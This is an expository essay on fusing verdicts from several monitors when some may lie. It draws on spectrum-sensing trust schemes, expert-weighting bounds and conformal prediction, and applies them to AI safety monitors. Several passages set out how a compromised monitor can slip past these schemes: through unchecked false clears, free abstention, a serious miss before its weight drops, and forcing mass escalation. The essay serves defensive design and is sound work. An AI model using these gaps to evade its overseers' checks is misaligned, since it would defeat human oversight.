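A system that repeatedly compares monitors can give less weight to those that often seem wrong. Researchers have tested this with Dempster-Shafer combination in spectrum sensing, where radios share readings to detect whether a licensed transmitter is using a frequency. *Secure Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for the Cognitive Radio Network Using Nonuniform Reliability* (Usman and Koo, 2014) lists four kinds of false reporter: those that always report "busy", those that always report "free", those that always report the opposite of what they observe, and those that report at random.

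*A robust cooperative spectrum sensing scheme based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2014) simulates six sensors for 10,000 rounds, with the transmitter active half of the time. Its scheme scores each sensor on how closely its current masses match the others' and how often it has agreed with the combined decision. The scheme excludes sensors whose relative trust is 0.7 or lower and discounts the rest. One type of attacker doubles low energy readings to create false alarms. The other also halves high readings to hide the transmitter.

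When the best of the six sensors sent false reports in both directions, the trust-based scheme outperformed all the alternatives, including a likelihood-ratio rule. With two such sensors, every other scheme got much worse. But when all the sensors were honest, the trust-based scheme did slightly worse than three of the alternatives, which had the advantage of using each sensor's average signal quality.

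*Faithworthy Collaborative Spectrum Sensing Based on Credibility and Evidence Theory* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports much the same result from another simulation of six sensors over 10,000 rounds. When the two best sensors sent false reports in both directions 80% of the time, all the rival schemes did worse than a single honest sensor. The paper's own scheme still performed well, but it did slightly worse than two rivals when there was no attack.

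The two schemes differ in how long an old reputation lasts. Suppose every sensor has agreed confidently with the combined decision for 1,000 rounds. One then starts sending confident false reports, and its similarity score falls to 60% of the best sensor's, but the combined decisions stay correct. By the formulas in the two papers, the 2014 scheme would accept about 110 false reports before excluding the sensor. The 2017 scheme reduces old reputation by 10% each round and would accept only one. But it would also exclude an honest sensor after one confident disagreement, even if that sensor were the only one to notice an attack.

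Trust based on agreement has a more serious problem when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor gains a point for each verdict that matches the truth, loses one for each that doesn't, and gets nothing for abstaining. With a base rate of 1%, a monitor that clears everything earns 98 points per 100 cases, while an honest A earns about 80. The useless monitor would therefore get more weight. In the spectrum experiments, the transmitter was active half the time, so a sensor that always reported "free" would score zero and A would score 70. Operators of AI monitors should score harmful and safe cases separately, which again requires labelled harmful cases.

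Li and colleagues used labelled past decisions to weight sources in their Dempster-Shafer method, and its average F1 score was 85.8, compared with 76.0 for Dempster's rule. They tested its robustness by corrupting 5% to 20% of the training features or labels at random. An attacker wouldn't spread the errors so evenly, so this doesn't test the method against deliberate attacks, even if the original labels were correct.

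The strongest guarantee for learned weights comes from Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997), in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. They let an adversary choose which experts abstain, what the others predict and what turns out to be true. One version of their method works as follows:

1. Give each expert a starting weight.
2. For each case, average the predictions of the experts that answer, using their current weights.
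3. Once the truth is known, raise the weight of those that gave it a higher probability than the average did, and lower the weight of the others in proportion.
4. Leave the weight of every expert that abstained unchanged.

Suppose A, B and C start with equal weights and put the probability of harm at 70%, 20% and 1%. The average is 30.3%. If the case turns out to be harmful, C's weight falls from 0.333 to 0.011, so C loses nearly all its influence after one exposed false report.

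With three experts and equal starting weights, the method's total log loss is at most ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than that of any expert that always answers. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. This bound holds even if an attacker controls the other two experts, so the method needs only one good expert, while a vote needs a majority. If experts sometimes abstain, the comparison is with the best fixed mixture of them, and the margin grows as the experts that answer each case hold less of that mixture's weight.

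The guarantee covers the total loss over many cases, so the manipulated monitor can still cause a serious miss before it loses its weight. The guarantee also requires the system to learn the truth after every case. If nobody examines a case that C falsely cleared, C keeps its influence. With random checks on 1% of cleared cases, C could send about 100 false clears on average before a check caught one. C also loses no weight by abstaining on cases it could judge, because an expert that abstains suffers no loss. The same rule protects honest specialists, so penalizing every abstention would discourage monitors from abstaining when they can't judge a case.

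### Guarantees when an attacker chooses the cases

Conformal prediction can tolerate limited manipulation if the operator plans for it. With three honest monitors and a 5% error limit on each prediction set, a majority vote omits the true label on at most 7.5% of cases. If an attacker controls one set and always leaves out the true label, the vote fails whenever either honest set also omits it, so the limit rises to 10%. If the operator instead keeps every label that appears in any set, the limit stays at 5%, but a single monitor can then force every case to escalate by listing both labels.

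False scores in the calibration set also have a bounded effect. In conformal prediction, coverage is the share of sets that contain the true label. Changing k of n calibration scores can lower the guaranteed coverage by at most k/(n + 1), because it can move the cutoff by at most k places in the original order. With 19 calibration cases, one false score can reduce a 95% guarantee to 90%. With 999, it lowers the guarantee by at most 0.1 percentage points. The operator can compensate by choosing a higher cutoff, but more sets will then contain both labels and need review. These limits apply to all cases together, so if only 1% of cases are harmful, every harmful case could still pass. Protecting against that requires a separate calibration on harmful cases.

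*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a method whose guarantees hold even when new cases don't resemble old ones. The method learns from labelled examples, then receives a batch of unlabelled test cases, which an attacker with full knowledge of the system may have chosen. It answers some and abstains on the rest. It guarantees a low error rate on the test cases and a low abstention rate on ordinary cases like those in training.

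*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) states that the error rate shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d measures the complexity of the allowed classification rules, so quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves the error bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that learning with arbitrary test cases requires both the option to abstain and access to the unlabelled test cases. A monitor that must decide on each action before the next one arrives can't collect a batch of test cases first.

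The guarantee also requires that the input still contain enough information to identify the right answer. It may help a single monitor that reads the whole case, but not a fusion rule that receives only verdicts. If C sends a false clear in the running example, the rule receives a flag and two clears. Some safe cases produce the same verdicts when every monitor is honest, so no rule that receives only verdicts can distinguish those cases from this one.

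The method limits abstention only on ordinary cases. An attacker can't make it give many wrong answers, but can make it abstain every time by submitting unfamiliar cases. An operator who sends all abstentions to people would still need enough reviewers to handle them.
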